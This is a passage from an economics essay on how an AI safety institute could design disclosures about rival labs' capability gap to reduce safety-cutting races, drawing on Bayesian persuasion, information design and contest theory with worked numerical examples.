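If a lab rushes because it can't tell where it stands, its curve is low at both ends and high in the middle, as in r = 4p(1 − p). This curve is concave everywhere, so full publication reduces rushing, here from 0.96 to zero. This is the extreme case of the earlier point that withholding results prolongs this kind of race.

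Many curves will be S-shaped, convex at low beliefs and concave at high ones. Even if each lab has a sharp threshold, the institute sees a smooth curve when it doesn't know everything the lab knows. A lab's own sources also reduce the institute's influence. Suppose A starts at 0.6 and then hears a rumour about the gap that is right 70% of the time. A's belief rises to 0.78 or falls to 0.39. If the institute stays silent, A now rushes 54% of the time instead of always. But under the institute's best signal, A rushes 30% of the time if the institute knows which rumour A heard and about 43% if it doesn't, up from 20% without the rumour. Bergemann and Morris find the same loss of influence in their investment example, although a weak enough source makes no difference there.

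### From a probability to a pass mark

The institute can reassure a lab in two-thirds of narrow cases without choosing them at random if it measures the gap more finely. Suppose the gap is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100 points, and a gap below 60 counts as narrow. The institute sets a pass mark of 20 and announces only whether A's lead has reached it. A then passes whenever the gap is wide, and also when it is narrow but at least 20, which is two-thirds of the narrow cases. After a pass, A believes the gap is equally likely to be narrow or wide, and it rushes only in the 20% of cases where it fails.

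The institute must not reveal where in the passing band the lead falls. If it also announced whether the lead had reached 60, A would rush at every lead between 20 and 60, and total rushing would return to 60%. Below the pass mark, the institute can publish exact figures without increasing rushing, since A rushes there anyway.

*Upper censorship* is a rule that reveals low values and pools high ones. *On Monotone Persuasion* (2024) considers rules that use cutoffs, as a pass mark does, without randomizing. It shows that upper censorship is the best of these rules if the sender's payoff is S-shaped and the state takes discrete values, such as whole points. Here, the payoff is S-shaped if A's caution rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off as A's expected lead grows.

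If a test has only two possible results, narrow and wide, a rule that doesn't randomize can only publish every result or none, and it can achieve at most 60%. An institute should therefore take fine-grained measurements even if it intends to publish only broad categories.

Other fields also use pass marks and broad grades. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention schools that give coarse grades and agencies that score hospitals. In *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure*, Goldstein and Leitner (2018) study how much a regulator should disclose of what it knows about banks. Disclosure can destroy banks' opportunities to share risk, as in Hirshleifer's market for claims to corn, but in some cases banks will not share risk without it. The best policy is full disclosure, no disclosure or a cutoff, depending on the conditions. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) credits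 Rayo and Segal with showing that the best disclosure typically sorts states into coarse groups.

### What a rational lab can and cannot complain about

In the example, half of the passes are issued when the lead is narrower than A would like. As with the notice to Lab B, a pass does not mislead a rational lab that knows the rule, because the lab already allows for those cases. A pass lowers A's belief that the lead is narrow from 60% to 50%, which is further from the truth if the lead is narrow and closer to it if the lead is wide.

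A could still object that the institute is holding back something valuable. As the table shows, the best signal leaves A no better off than silence and much worse off than full publication. An institute can defend the rule as honest, but not as serving the lab's interest.

The wording also matters, because "the lead is at least 20 points" is true whenever the institute issues it, while "the lead is comfortable" would be false half the time. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting* distinguishes sophisticated receivers, who allow for how the sender selected the information, from naive ones, who don't. A naive lab might take general reassurance as proof of a wide gap, but both kinds of lab would learn the same thing from the literal statement about 20 points.

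The institute also has to publish its rule in advance, because an AI lab might see only a few notices a year and would struggle to work out the rule from them. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) studies receivers who must learn the sender's rule over repeated rounds, with safety alerts as one example, and derives a minimum number of observations that depends on the number of states.

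### Labs that make mistakes

Some people adjust their beliefs too little in response to evidence. De Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, show that the string method still works for many such errors, provided that the sender redraws the payoff graph to show what the receiver will do at each correct posterior. Suppose A moves only 80% of the way from its prior to the correct posterior. A pass mark of 20 leaves A's belief at 52%, and it rushes every time, as if the institute had said nothing. Raising the pass mark to about 24 brings A's belief down to 50% and limits rushing to 24% of the time. If A moved less than a sixth of the way, even proof of a wide lead would not stop it from rushing.

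Other errors make the institute's task easier. A lab that ignored its prior and weighed only the message would stay careful even if the institute issued a pass every time. But the institute would be exploiting a mistake, and could no longer say that its rule deceives nobody. De Clippel and Zhang also prove that, across all persuasion problems, rational receivers are neither always easier nor always harder to persuade than receivers with the errors they study, as long as different correct posteriors still lead to different beliefs.

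Random errors weaken the textbook signal more. A lab that is exactly indifferent and chooses with a little noise will rush half the time. Suppose that A rushes with probability 1/(1 + e^(−5(2p − 1))), which is over 99% when it is sure that the gap is narrow and under 1% when it is sure that the gap is wide. The pass mark of 20 now gives 60% rushing, which is no better than full publication. The best pass mark is about 41, which reduces rushing to 49%. It reassures A in only a third of narrow cases, and a pass leaves A's belief that the gap is narrow at about one-third. The same form of rule can still be optimal, since *Rationality-Robust Information Design* (2022) proves that, in the setting it studies, some censorship rule is optimal however noisy the receiver is.

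Noise and slow updating are both reasons to set a higher pass mark, so the institute reveals more than it would to a perfectly rational lab. Uncertainty about the lab's threshold is a similar reason to set the mark higher.

Experimental evidence supports this. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, had students at New York University play a version of the prosecutor's game. The computer drew a ball that was red with probability one-third. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earned $2 whenever the receiver guessed red. In theory, the sender should report half of the blue balls as blue and every other ball as red. Most receivers guessed red once their evidence passed a threshold, but the threshold varied between people. Against these receivers, the sender's best rule was to report more of the blue balls as blue,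 which works out at about 63%. Partial disclosure still earned the sender more than full disclosure, and full disclosure earned more than none.

The students who played the sender made the opposite mistake. When they could commit fully, they conveyed less information on average than even the theory recommends, and much less than would have served them best. Guessing colours for $2 is very different from running an AI lab, but the result suggests that a designer can lose more by revealing too little than by revealing slightly too much.

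## Design signals for several developers at once

In the last example, the pass mark reassured one lab while its rival's behaviour stayed fixed. In a real race, the rival also reads the reports, and each lab's choice depends partly on what it thinks the other has learned. If Lab A learns that the gap is narrow, its response may depend on whether Lab B has learned it too, and on whether B knows that A knows. The string method tracks a single belief, so it does not work when labs learn different things. Bergemann and Morris avoid this problem by directly working out which patterns of behaviour information can produce.

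### Every outcome that information can produce

Write θ for the state, a for a list of actions with one entry per player, and π(a, θ) for the probability that this state and these actions occur together. Doval and Eilat (2023), in *The Core of Bayesian Persuasion*, give a compact definition of Bayes correlated equilibrium, which they credit to a 2016 paper by Bergemann and Morris. The distribution π qualifies if it meets two conditions:

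Σ π(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) × [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0, for every player i and every pair of actions aᵢ and aᵢ′;

Σ π(a, θ) = μ₀(θ), for every state θ.

Here uᵢ is player i's payoff, a₋ᵢ is the other players' actions, and μ₀ is the prior. The first condition, which sums over the states and the other players' actions, is the obedience constraint. It requires that when the designer recommends aᵢ, switching to aᵢ′ does not raise player i's expected payoff. The second condition, which sums over all lists of actions, requires each state to occur as often as it does under the prior, because information cannot change that frequency.

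A player who hears a recommendation would normally calculate its posterior by dividing by the probability of hearing it. But this positive number divides both sides of the comparison, so it cancels, and the constraint is linear in the probabilities in π. The designer's objective, such as the average number of rushing labs, is a weighted sum of the same probabilities. Minimising it under these constraints is a *linear program*, which standard software solves easily.

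An institute could send scores, charts or long reports instead of recommendations, but recommendations can produce the same equilibrium behavior. The institute can replace each report with the action that the lab takes in equilibrium after reading it. Several different reports may lead a lab to stay careful. If care is best after each of them, it is also best on average across them, so a lab that hears only "be careful" will still obey. Conversely, any set of recommendations that meets the constraints is itself a workable information structure. Economists call this argument the *revelation principle*. It assumes that when there are several equilibria, the labs play the one the designer prefers. A cautious regulator will want to drop that assumption.

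The recommendation to "rush" is shorthand for any news that leaves a lab preferring to rush, such as proof that the gap is narrow. No institute would write the word in a report.

Labs also have their own information. Bergemann and Morris allow for this by letting the recommendation depend on what each lab already knows, which adds an obedience constraint for each thing a lab might know. If the institute doesn't know what the labs know, it must also get them to report it.

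### Two labs whose rushing conflicts

The invented example extends to two labs. Both start with A's prior of 60% that the gap is narrow. If the other lab stays careful, a lab that rushes gains 1 when the gap is narrow and loses 1 when it is wide, as A did in the earlier example. The laggard gains from rushing when the gap is narrow because it has a real chance of overtaking the leader.

Suppose also that a lab gains 0.5 less from rushing when its rival rushes too, perhaps because two hurried launches split the same customers. Rushing is then a *strategic substitute*, meaning that the more one lab rushes, the less the other wants to. When both rush, each gains 0.5 if the gap is narrow and loses 1.5 if it is wide.

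Let n₀, n₁ and n₂ be the probabilities that the gap is narrow and that zero, one or two labs rush. Let w₀, w₁ and w₂ be the same for a wide gap. The labs are interchangeable, so the institute loses nothing by treating them alike, and when only one lab rushes it is equally likely to be either. The institute's full problem is to make

2n₂ + n₁ + 2w₂ + w₁

as small as possible, subject to these constraints:

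- **Prior:** n₀ + n₁ + n₂ = 0.6 and w₀ + w₁ + w₂ = 0.4.
- **Obeying "be careful":** n₀ + 0.25n₁ ≤ w₀ + 0.75w₁.
- **Obeying "rush":** 0.5n₂ + 0.5n₁ ≥ 1.5w₂ + 0.5w₁.
- **Probabilities:** none of the six numbers is negative.

The 0.25 in the second line comes from cases where the gap is narrow and only the other lab rushes. A given lab is the careful one in half of the n₁ cases, and it would gain 0.5 by rushing too. The other coefficients follow in the same way.

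A public signal gives both labs the same belief, so the string method still works. Neither lab needs to rush while the shared belief in a narrow gap is at most one-half. One lab rushes at beliefs between one-half and three-quarters, and both rush above that. The middle range also has an equilibrium in which both labs randomise, but it does not improve the result. The string under this graph rises from 0 at a belief of one-half to 2 at certainty, and its height at 0.6 is 0.40. The institute can achieve this with the pass mark designed for one lab, and both labs then rush in the 20% of cases that fall short of it.

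Private signals do better, leaving 0.267 labs rushing on average. The linear program's solution is n₀ = 1/3, n₁ = 4/15, n₂ = 0 and w₀ = 0.4. Out of 15 equally likely cases, the gap is narrow in nine and wide in six. The institute tells both labs to be careful in all six wide cases and in five of the narrow ones. In two of the remaining four narrow cases, it tells only A that the gap is narrow, and in the other two it tells only B.

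Lab A is told "be careful" in 13 of the 15 cases. The gap is narrow in seven of those, so A puts the probability of a narrow gap at 54%. That would be enough to make A rush if it were sure that B would stay careful. But in two of the seven cases B is already rushing, and A would gain only 0.5 by disobeying. A's total gain from disobeying in the 13 cases is 5 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 − 6 × 1 = 0, so it obeys. The possibility that the other lab is rushing helps keep each lab careful.

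A short calculation confirms that no rule can do better. The constraint on "be careful" says that n₀ + 0.25n₁ − w₀ − 0.75w₁ is never positive. Adding four-thirds of that quantity to the average number of rushing labs therefore cannot raise it. The result is

2n₂ + (4/3)(n₁ + n₀) + 2w₂ − (4/3)w₀,

which is at least (4/3)(0.6) − (4/3)(0.4) = 4/15 under any rule.

| Regime | Labs rushing on average | At least one rushes | Both rush |
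|---|---|---|---|
| Silence, with one lab rushing | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |
| Full publication | 1.20 | 60% | 60% |
| Best public signal | 0.40 | 20% | 20% |
| Best private signals | 0.267 | 26.7% | 0% |

The private design works only if the labs keep their messages secret from each other. Suppose they compare messages, or one leaks. If both heard "be careful", they stay careful, since the gap is narrow in only five of those 11 cases. But if one heard that the gap is narrow, the other now knows it too, and both rush. The average rises to 8/15, or 0.53, which is worse than the best public signal. The institute would also be giving one lab a commercially valuable warning and withholding it from the other. Each lab has the same chance of receiving the warning, but one that later discovers it missed out may still think it was treated unfairly.

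### One rushing lab or two

The last two columns of the table show that the better design depends on what the institute wants to minimise. Private signals are better for minimising the average number of rushing labs. The public signal is better for minimising the chance that any lab rushes, which is 20% under the public signal and 26.7% under private signals. No private design can do better than the public signal on this measure, because minimising that chance means making n₀ as large as possible. The constraint on "be careful" caps n₀ at 0.4, and the public signal reaches that cap.

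Most regulators will fall between these aims, so they need to decide on k, the ratio of the harm from two labs rushing to the harm from one. If the harm from one lab rushing is set to 1, the best public signal leads both labs to rush in a fifth of cases, for an expected harm of k/5. The private signals lead one lab to rush in 4/15 of cases, for an expected harm of 4/15. Private signals are therefore better if k exceeds 4/3.

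The ratio k depends on how a disaster happens. If each rushing lab independently causes one with probability d, two rushing labs cause at least one with probability 2d − d², so k is 2 − d. Private signals are then better unless d exceeds two-thirds. At d = 0.1, the chance of disaster is 2.7% under the private signals and 3.8% under the public one. But if a single rushing lab is certain to cause a disaster (d = 1), the chances are 26.7% and 20%.

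In the race models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, only the winner's system can do damage, so a lone rushing lab is dangerous only if it wins. If it wins with probability v, then k is 1/v, and private signals are better when v is below three-quarters. In a highly decisive race the lone rusher nearly always wins, so the public signal is better.

Bergemann and Morris distinguish two reasons for a designer to care whether players act alike. An *intrinsic* reason comes from the designer's own aim, and an *instrumental* reason comes from the obedience constraints. An institute that cares only about how many labs rush has no intrinsic reason to care whether they rush together. It separates them because this makes labs more willing to obey a recommendation to be careful. An institute that wants to avoid any rushing at all has an intrinsic reason to make labs rush together,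 so that rushing occurs in as few cases as possible. In this example, that reason outweighs the instrumental reason to separate them.

They illustrate intrinsic reasons with a government that wants at least one of two firms to invest, whatever the state of the economy. When conditions are bad, the government privately tells one firm to invest and the other not to. Each firm is willing to follow the advice to invest because it also hears it whenever conditions are good. The government therefore always gets at least one investor, which it could not do by giving both firms the same news.

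### When one lab's rushing encourages the other

Now suppose that a rival's rushing raises the gain from rushing by 0.5. A lab may fear being left behind, or may see little point in protecting a world that its rival is already endangering. Rushing is then a *strategic complement*. The aim, the prior and the ban on negative probabilities stay the same, but the obedience constraints become:

- **Obeying "be careful":** n₀ + 0.75n₁ ≤ w₀ + 0.25w₁.
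- **Obeying "rush":** 1.5n₂ + 0.5n₁ ≥ 0.5w₂ + 0.5w₁.

Alarming one lab at a time no longer works, because under the earlier private rule a lab told "be careful" would gain 5 × 1 + 2 × 1.5 − 6 × 1 = 2 over the 13 cases by rushing. The institute's best rule is now n₀ = 0.4, n₁ = 0, n₂ = 0.2 and w₀ = 0.4. This rule always sends both labs the same message, so a public signal would work equally well. On average, 0.40 labs rush, and there is a 20% chance that at least one lab rushes.

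The proof works as before. Adding twice the quantity n₀ + 0.75n₁ − w₀ − 0.25w₁, which is never positive, to the average number of rushing labs gives 2n₂ + 2.5n₁ + 2n₀ + 2w₂ + 0.5w₁ − 2w₀. This sum is at least 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.40, so the average is too. The public signal remains best for any k up to 4. For larger k, avoiding a double rush matters so much that private signals are better again, despite the complementarity.

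The pass mark performs equally well in both versions because it never requires a lab to stay careful while its rival rushes. This makes it attractive to an institute that doesn't know which version it faces, provided that both labs stay careful after a pass. In the version with complements, both labs could instead rush after a pass because each expects the other to.

The formal race models mostly point to complements. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, when both capabilities are public, state i's best safety level between the limits of 0 and 1 satisfies

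sᵢ − (1 − η)sⱼ = 1/(m(1 − Pᵢ)),

where Pᵢ is its chance of winning. If the rival lowers its safety sⱼ, it also becomes more likely to win, so Pᵢ falls. Both changes push sᵢ down. The apparent copying of rivals' moves in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han points the same way.

Unequal labs, however, may respond differently to each other. Serena (2021), in *Harnessing beliefs to optimally disclose contestants' types*, studies a contest in which a strong player tries harder when its rival does, while a weak player gives up. The linear program can model such a pair by giving each lab its own constraints. Suppose that B's rushing raises A's gain by 0.5, while A's rushing lowers B's gain by 0.5. An average of 0.32 labs then rush under the best private signals, compared with 0.40 under the best public signal. The private signals alert A alone in 24% of cases and B alone in 8%. The institute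 alerts A more often because B is less inclined to rush when it thinks A may be rushing, whereas A is more inclined to rush when it thinks B may be.

### What contest research says to a designer who wants less effort

Economists have studied similar questions in *contests*, where players exert effort to win a prize and can't recover that effort if they lose. The organiser usually wants more effort, as an employer does when workers compete for a promotion, whereas an institute that sees rushing as effort wants less. The same models still apply because the set of Bayes correlated equilibria doesn't depend on what the designer wants, but the policy that minimises effort need not be the reverse of the one that maximises it.

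Zhang and Zhou (2016), in *Information Disclosure in Contests*, consider two players, A and B. Everyone knows how much A values the prize, but only B knows how much B does. Each player's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, so luck plays a large part. The organiser commits to a public signal about B's value. In the 2014 working-paper version, they show that total effort at any posterior is

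E[√v_B] × E[1/√v_B] / (1/v_A + E[1/v_B]),

where v_A and v_B are the two values and E is the average over what A believes about B.

If B's value can be only high or low, this expression is convex in A's belief when v_A is at least the square root of v_H × v_L, and concave when v_A is below it. Full disclosure therefore maximises effort against a strong A, and silence maximises it against a weak A. Whatever the prior, no partial signal produces more effort than the better of these two policies. A designer who wants less effort should do the reverse, staying silent when A is strong and disclosing fully when A is weak. Suppose the institute wants less effort and B's value is equally likely to be 1 or 4. If A's value is 3, total effort is 1.17 under silence and 1.23 under full disclosure, so the institute should say nothing. If A's value is 1, total effort is 0.69 under silence and 0.65 under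 full disclosure, so it should publish.

The reversal no longer holds in general when B's value has three or more possibilities. Zhang and Zhou show that effort is then neither convex nor concave overall, and that the best signal for raising it almost never leaves more than two values possible. In one counterexample from their formula, B's value is 4, 6.25 or 9 with equal probability, and A's is 8. Full disclosure maximises effort, but silence does not minimise it. A signal that tells A either that B's value is 4 or 9, or that it is 4 or 6.25, can produce about 0.03% less effort than silence. A difference that small has little practical importance for a regulator, although it limits the theorem.

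### Announce only that both are weak

Serena lets both players have private information. Each is independently strong with probability p and weak otherwise, and strong players find effort easier. For each combination of types, the organiser commits to either revealing both types publicly or saying nothing. Always revealing produces more effort than always concealing when p is above one-half, and less when p is below it. Revealing the types only when both players are strong produces the most effort at any p, while revealing them only when both are weak produces the least.

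An institute that reversed the first rule would conceal two strong players and reveal every other pair. This would have the same effect as full disclosure, because players would infer from silence that both were strong. Serena derives the effort-minimising rule separately. Under that rule, a weak player who hears nothing knows that its rival is strong. The strong rival doesn't know whom it faces, so it guards against another strong player, which discourages the weak one further. Two strong players never learn that they are evenly matched, so they compete less fiercely than they would if they knew.

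Luck has less influence in an *all-pay auction*, a contest in which the player who makes the greater effort always wins. Another paper called *Information Disclosure in Contests* (Chen, 2019) uses this model to compare private and public signals. Two players independently place a high or low value on the prize. The organiser can privately send each player a signal about the other's value that is correct with probability q. Chen proves that any such signal with q above one-half lowers total effort compared with sending no signal, and that partly accurate ones also leave the players better off.

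Public signals can instead raise total effort. In one of Chen's examples, each player values winning at 2 or 1 with equal probability, and total effort is 1.25 if the organiser discloses nothing. It rises to 1.44 if the organiser uses a public message that always appears when the players' values are equal and half the time when they are not. Players who see the message infer that they are probably well matched, and their effort uses up everything they could hope to gain. An institute would send much the same message by announcing that two models fell in the same performance band.

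Chen concludes that public disclosure can backfire while private disclosure always reduces expenditure. But a public signal can reduce it more than a private one. With the same values, a private signal that is 65% accurate lowers total effort from 1.25 to 1.14. Serena's rule of announcing only that both players are weak is a public signal, and solving Chen's model for it gives a total effort of 0.75, lower than under any of these private signals.

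A player who finds effort half as burdensome behaves like one who values the prize twice as much, so the two models are directly comparable. The total effort figures below assume that values of 2 and 1 are equally likely.

| What the organiser reveals | Luck matters (Serena's contest) | Greater effort always wins (Chen's contest) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.708 | 1.25 |
| Everything | 0.708 | 1.13 |
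| Only that both are strong | 0.714 | 1.17 |
| Only that both are weak | 0.700 | 0.75 |

The same rule produces the least effort in both columns, but it helps much more in one than in the other. Where luck matters, the best and worst rules are only 2% apart. In a decisive race, where the greater effort always wins, announcing only that both players are weak cuts effort by 40% compared with silence. Disclosure design is therefore likely to matter most in decisive races. The second-worst rule also differs between the columns, so an institute cannot apply a ranking from one contest to another without checking how much luck is involved.

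The table also shows that the players' interests differ from the institute's, so the regime labs would vote for may not be the one that slows them down. In Chen's contest, players exert less effort under full disclosure than under silence, but they are no better off because the player who values the prize less sometimes wins it, which offsets this gain. The 65% private signal leaves the players better off than full disclosure does, but it produces slightly more effort.

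### How far the contest results carry over

The rule of announcing only that both players are weak works largely by persuading weak players to give up, because competing takes effort and they would probably lose. In the race models, though, a laggard cuts corners no matter how far behind it is, because it gives up nothing by taking part. The contest results are therefore a poor guide if a lagging lab can skip its safety tests for free, but a better one if rushing uses up money and computing power that the lab would rather save.

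Labs' strengths are also probably related, because labs hire from the same pool of researchers and buy the same chips, whereas both Serena and Chen assume they are independent. Chen, Serena and Wang (2019), in *Disclosure Policies in All-pay Auctions with Affiliated Values*, allow the players' values to be related. They find that full disclosure always benefits the players, and that it lowers their expected total effort if the relationship is weak. An institute should therefore be wary of relying on the result about effort when labs' strengths are closely related.

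The contest models also don't show whether messages should be public or private. Serena considers only public announcements. Chen's private signals are independent of each other given the players' values, which rules out coordinated messages like those in the two-lab example. *The Secret Behind The Tortoise and the Hare* (Melo Ponce, 2018) uses Bayes correlated equilibrium to search all possible signals in a simpler contest between two players. Each player is weak or strong and chooses to work or shirk, and a weak player who works can beat a strong one who shirks.

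The organiser would like to tell equal players that they are equal and tell unequal players nothing. It cannot do this publicly, because players who heard nothing would infer that they were unequal. Melo Ponce finds that the best signals are private, give the two players different information and are usually correlated. In a wide range of cases, the organiser sometimes tells a weak player exactly whom it faces, without the strong player knowing. The strong player then works because it cannot rule out a determined opponent. An institute that wanted to reduce effort would have to solve the program again with an objective that penalises effort. The obedience constraints would stay the same, but the solution would not necessarily be to inform the strong player instead.

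A regulator may learn what labs are doing as well as how capable they are. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) proves that, when players have no private information about their abilities, total effort rises as they learn more about their rivals' earlier efforts. A designer who wants less effort should therefore hide those earlier efforts. As in the earlier example of two firms, a player whose effort is visible does more in order to make its rival do less. News that a lab is testing carefully may still calm its competitors, but regular reports of each lab's spending on its next model could encourage the leader to spend more.

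## Protect the design against bad equilibria and a wrong model

The pass mark of 20 performs so well in the examples because it reassures a lab just enough to keep it careful, but this leaves no room for error. It fails if each lab expects the other to rush, if a lab is slightly quicker to rush than the institute assumed, or if a little news arrives from elsewhere. The usual protection is to reassure labs in fewer cases, so an institute has to decide how much performance to give up to guard against these failures.

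### When each lab expects the other to rush

In the two-lab example where rushing is a strategic complement, a lab that puts the probability of a narrow gap at p gains 2p − 1 by rushing alone and 2p − 0.5 by rushing alongside its rival. After a pass, p is one-half, so a lab gains nothing by rushing alone but half a point by rushing with its rival. Both labs rushing is therefore an equilibrium. Both staying careful is also an equilibrium, and the earlier figure of 20% is based on it. If the labs settle on rushing, they rush in every case, compared with 60% of cases under full publication.

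*Adversarial selection* means judging a design by the worst equilibrium it allows instead of the best. *On Information Design in Games* (Mathevet, Perego and Taneva, 2020) extends the string method to several players by tracking their beliefs about each other's beliefs as well as about the state. The extended method works under various assumptions about which equilibrium the players choose, and the paper uses it to solve an investment game under adversarial selection. *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Morris, Oyama and Takahashi, 2024) characterises what a designer can achieve under adversarial selection in a broad class of games with two actions and strategic complements.

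A regulator has a practical reason for this pessimism. Morris and colleagues mention a theory in which people keep doing what they did before unless switching is the only reasonable choice. If labs are already cutting safety work, an announcement that makes care a reasonable choice, but not the only one, may change nothing.

The institute can rule out the bad equilibrium with a public signal only if care is worthwhile even for a lab that is sure its rival will rush. That requires 2p − 0.5 ≤ 0, so a pass must lower the labs' belief that the gap is narrow to 0.25. Since the beliefs 0.25 and 1 must average to the prior of 0.6, the labs pass 53.3% of the time and both rush the other 46.7%. The pass mark rises from 20 to about 47.

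A lab that expects its rival to rush is indifferent at exactly 0.25, so the institute should aim slightly lower. *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures* (2024) notes that designers in this position can typically get as close as they like to the best guaranteed result without reaching it.

If the labs would have stayed careful after a pass at the lower mark of 20, using the higher mark raises the probability of rushing by nearly 27 percentage points, from 20% to 46.7%. Suppose instead that after such a pass they choose the careful equilibrium with probability g. The lower mark then leads to rushing with probability 1 − 0.8g, which is below 46.7% only if g exceeds two-thirds. An institute that has no idea how labs will read each other's intentions should use the higher mark.

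Strategic substitutes don't create this problem. With substitutes, a lab has no reason to rush after a pass at 20, whatever its rival does. The private design for substitutes is also safe if the institute reassures the labs slightly less often, because a lab is most tempted to rush when its rival rushes as little as possible, and the design already allows for that case.

### Strong and weak assurances

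Private messages can reduce what the institute gives up to rule out the bad equilibrium. Another invented design for the version with complements uses a strong assurance and a weak one. Out of 45 equally likely cases, the gap is wide in 18 and narrow in 27. In all 18 wide cases and six of the narrow ones, the institute sends the strong assurance to one lab, chosen at random, and the weak one to the other. In four more narrow cases it sends both labs the weak assurance, and in the remaining 17 it tells both that the gap is narrow.

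Lab A receives the strong assurance in 12 cases, and the gap is narrow in three of them, or 25%. At that probability, A stays careful even if it is sure that B will rush. A receives the weak assurance in 16 cases, and the gap is narrow in seven of them, or 44%. At that probability, A would rush if it expected B to rush, but B has the strong assurance in 12 of the 16 cases and will be careful in those. Even if B rushed in the other four, A's total gain from rushing over the 16 cases would be 3 × 1 + 4 × 1.5 − 9 × 1 = 0, so A stays careful.

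Both labs therefore rush only in the 17 cases where they know the gap is narrow, which is 38% of the time, compared with 47% under the safe public signal. As before, the institute has to make the assurances slightly stronger than this to remove the indifference.

Unlike the private design for substitutes, this one still works if the messages leak. If the labs compare messages and find one strong assurance and one weak one, they learn that the gap is narrow in six of 24 such cases (25%), and both stay careful. If they find two weak assurances, they know that the gap is narrow, and both rush. The total rises to 21 of 45 cases (46.7%), the same as under the public signal.

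Morris and colleagues give a general test for such designs, called *sequential obedience*. In the test, the designer asks the players one at a time, in a random order, to take the action the designer prefers. Each player, without knowing its place in the order, must strictly want to comply even if only the players asked earlier do so. The designer may choose the odds of each order and vary them with the state. Morris and colleagues prove that any outcome guaranteed in the worst equilibrium must pass this test and satisfy the ordinary obedience constraints. Meeting both conditions is also essentially enough if there is a state in which the preferred action is best whatever the others do. For the two labs, a wide gap is such a state.

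In the example, a lab gains 0.5 − 2p by being careful if its rival rushes and 1 − 2p if its rival is careful. If each lab is equally likely to come first or second in the order, the average gain is 0.75 − 2p, which is positive when p is below 0.375. The institute can therefore reassure both labs in up to 64% of cases, leaving a 36% chance of rushing. If the labs' belief p is above 0.375, a lab that thinks its rival is equally likely to rush or be careful does better by rushing, and no arrangement of messages can rule out the bad equilibrium.

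Morris and colleagues get close to such limits by using a long series of private messages, which can be thought of as numbered notices. A lab that receives notice 1 is almost certain that the gap is wide, so it stays careful whatever its rival does. A lab with notice 2 thinks its rival is about equally likely to have notice 1 or notice 3. Knowing that a rival with notice 1 will be careful is just enough to make it careful too. The same reasoning applies to notice 3, and so on up the series.

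A regulator might reasonably object that real executives are unlikely to follow such a chain, and the gain is small. Two kinds of assurance already lower the chance of rushing to 38%, and the entire series would lower it by less than two more percentage points.

These results also hold when the players differ. In the main example of Morris and colleagues, two firms decide whether to invest, at a cost of 7 for one and 8 for the other. An investing firm earns 3 if the other also invests and a further 9 if conditions are good, which happens half the time. A designer who can count on the best equilibrium gets an average of 1.9 firms to invest, but the same messages also allow an equilibrium in which neither firm ever invests. The designer can guarantee an average of at most 1.5, by persuading both firms to invest whenever conditions are good and half the time when they are bad. A public signal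 could guarantee only about 1.29.

In the guaranteed solution, the two labs always act alike. Morris and colleagues prove that this is generally optimal if the players' payoffs are not too unequal and the designer does not prefer them to act differently. When the labs' choices are complements, a pessimistic institute should therefore try to get both labs to be careful at the same time, even if that means sending them different messages.

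Releasing information over time may make some of this caution unnecessary. In the setting of *Informational Puts* (2024), a designer who can add information during the game can make the best achievable outcome the only equilibrium.

### Why recommendations are not enough

The strong and weak assurances lead to the same action, so a designer who sent only recommendations would merge them into "be careful". In the example, with only two messages for each lab, the institute cannot guarantee a chance of rushing below 46.7%. The linear program in the previous section does not show this because it solves only for the best equilibrium.

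*What it is to Obey* (Whitmeyer, 2026) considers designers who rate a set of possible equilibria anywhere from its worst member to its best, as long as small changes in the set cause only small changes in the rating. When players are uncertain about the state, recommending actions is sufficient in every game if and only if the designer assumes that her preferred equilibrium will occur. Any other designer would do strictly better in some game by telling players more than what to do.

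In his example, each of two players has a *target*, which is one of two available actions, and a *role*. One player, chosen at random, is the leader and the other is the follower. The leader wants to hit its own target. The follower wants to hit its target if the leader does and to miss if the leader misses. The payoffs are as follows.

| Player's role and action | Other player hits | Other player misses |
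|---|---|---|
| Leader, hits | 0 | 0 |
| Leader, misses | −1 | −1 |
| Follower, hits | 0 | −2 |
| Follower, misses | −1 | 1 |
| Role unknown, hits | 0 | −1 |
| Role unknown, misses | −1 | 0 |

The designer wants both players to hit their targets. If she recommends the target to each player, she uses both available messages and cannot also reveal the roles. The last two rows then apply, and each player wants to do whatever the other does. Both hitting and both missing are therefore equilibria.

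If the designer also announces the roles, the leader hits its target whatever the follower does. The follower knows this and hits its own target too, so the bad equilibrium disappears. The announcement doesn't change anyone's behavior in the good equilibrium, so a designer who considered only that equilibrium would see no reason to make it.

Despite Whitmeyer's result, recommendations are enough in the strategic substitutes example. They are also enough for a designer who always expects the worst, provided there is no uncertainty about the state. But labs are uncertain about the gap, so an institute has to check whether an apparently redundant fact would rule out a bad equilibrium. For example, a public statement that one lab has already committed to a full set of safety tests could affect its rival the way announcing the roles affects the follower.

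### When a lab is quicker to rush than expected

The institute may also misjudge a lab's payoffs. Suppose Lab A's true threshold in the one-lab example is 0.45 instead of 0.5. A pass at 20 lowers the lab's belief only to 0.5, so it rushes after a pass as well as after a failure. Full publication would be better, because the lab would then rush 60% of the time instead of always.

The institute can guard against a threshold below 0.5 by aiming for a belief of 0.4. A then passes two-thirds of the time, at a pass mark of about 33, and rushes in the other third. If the threshold really is 0.5, A rushes 13 percentage points more often than it would under a signal aimed at 0.5, but the signal works for any threshold down to 0.4.

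A smaller margin leads to less rushing. If the institute is sure of the threshold to within 0.01, it can aim for 0.49 and keep rushing to 21.6%. Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026) show in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* that this pattern is typical. In almost all persuasion problems with finitely many states and actions, a tiny error about the receiver's preferences lowers the sender's payoff very little, provided that she allows for the error when choosing her signal.

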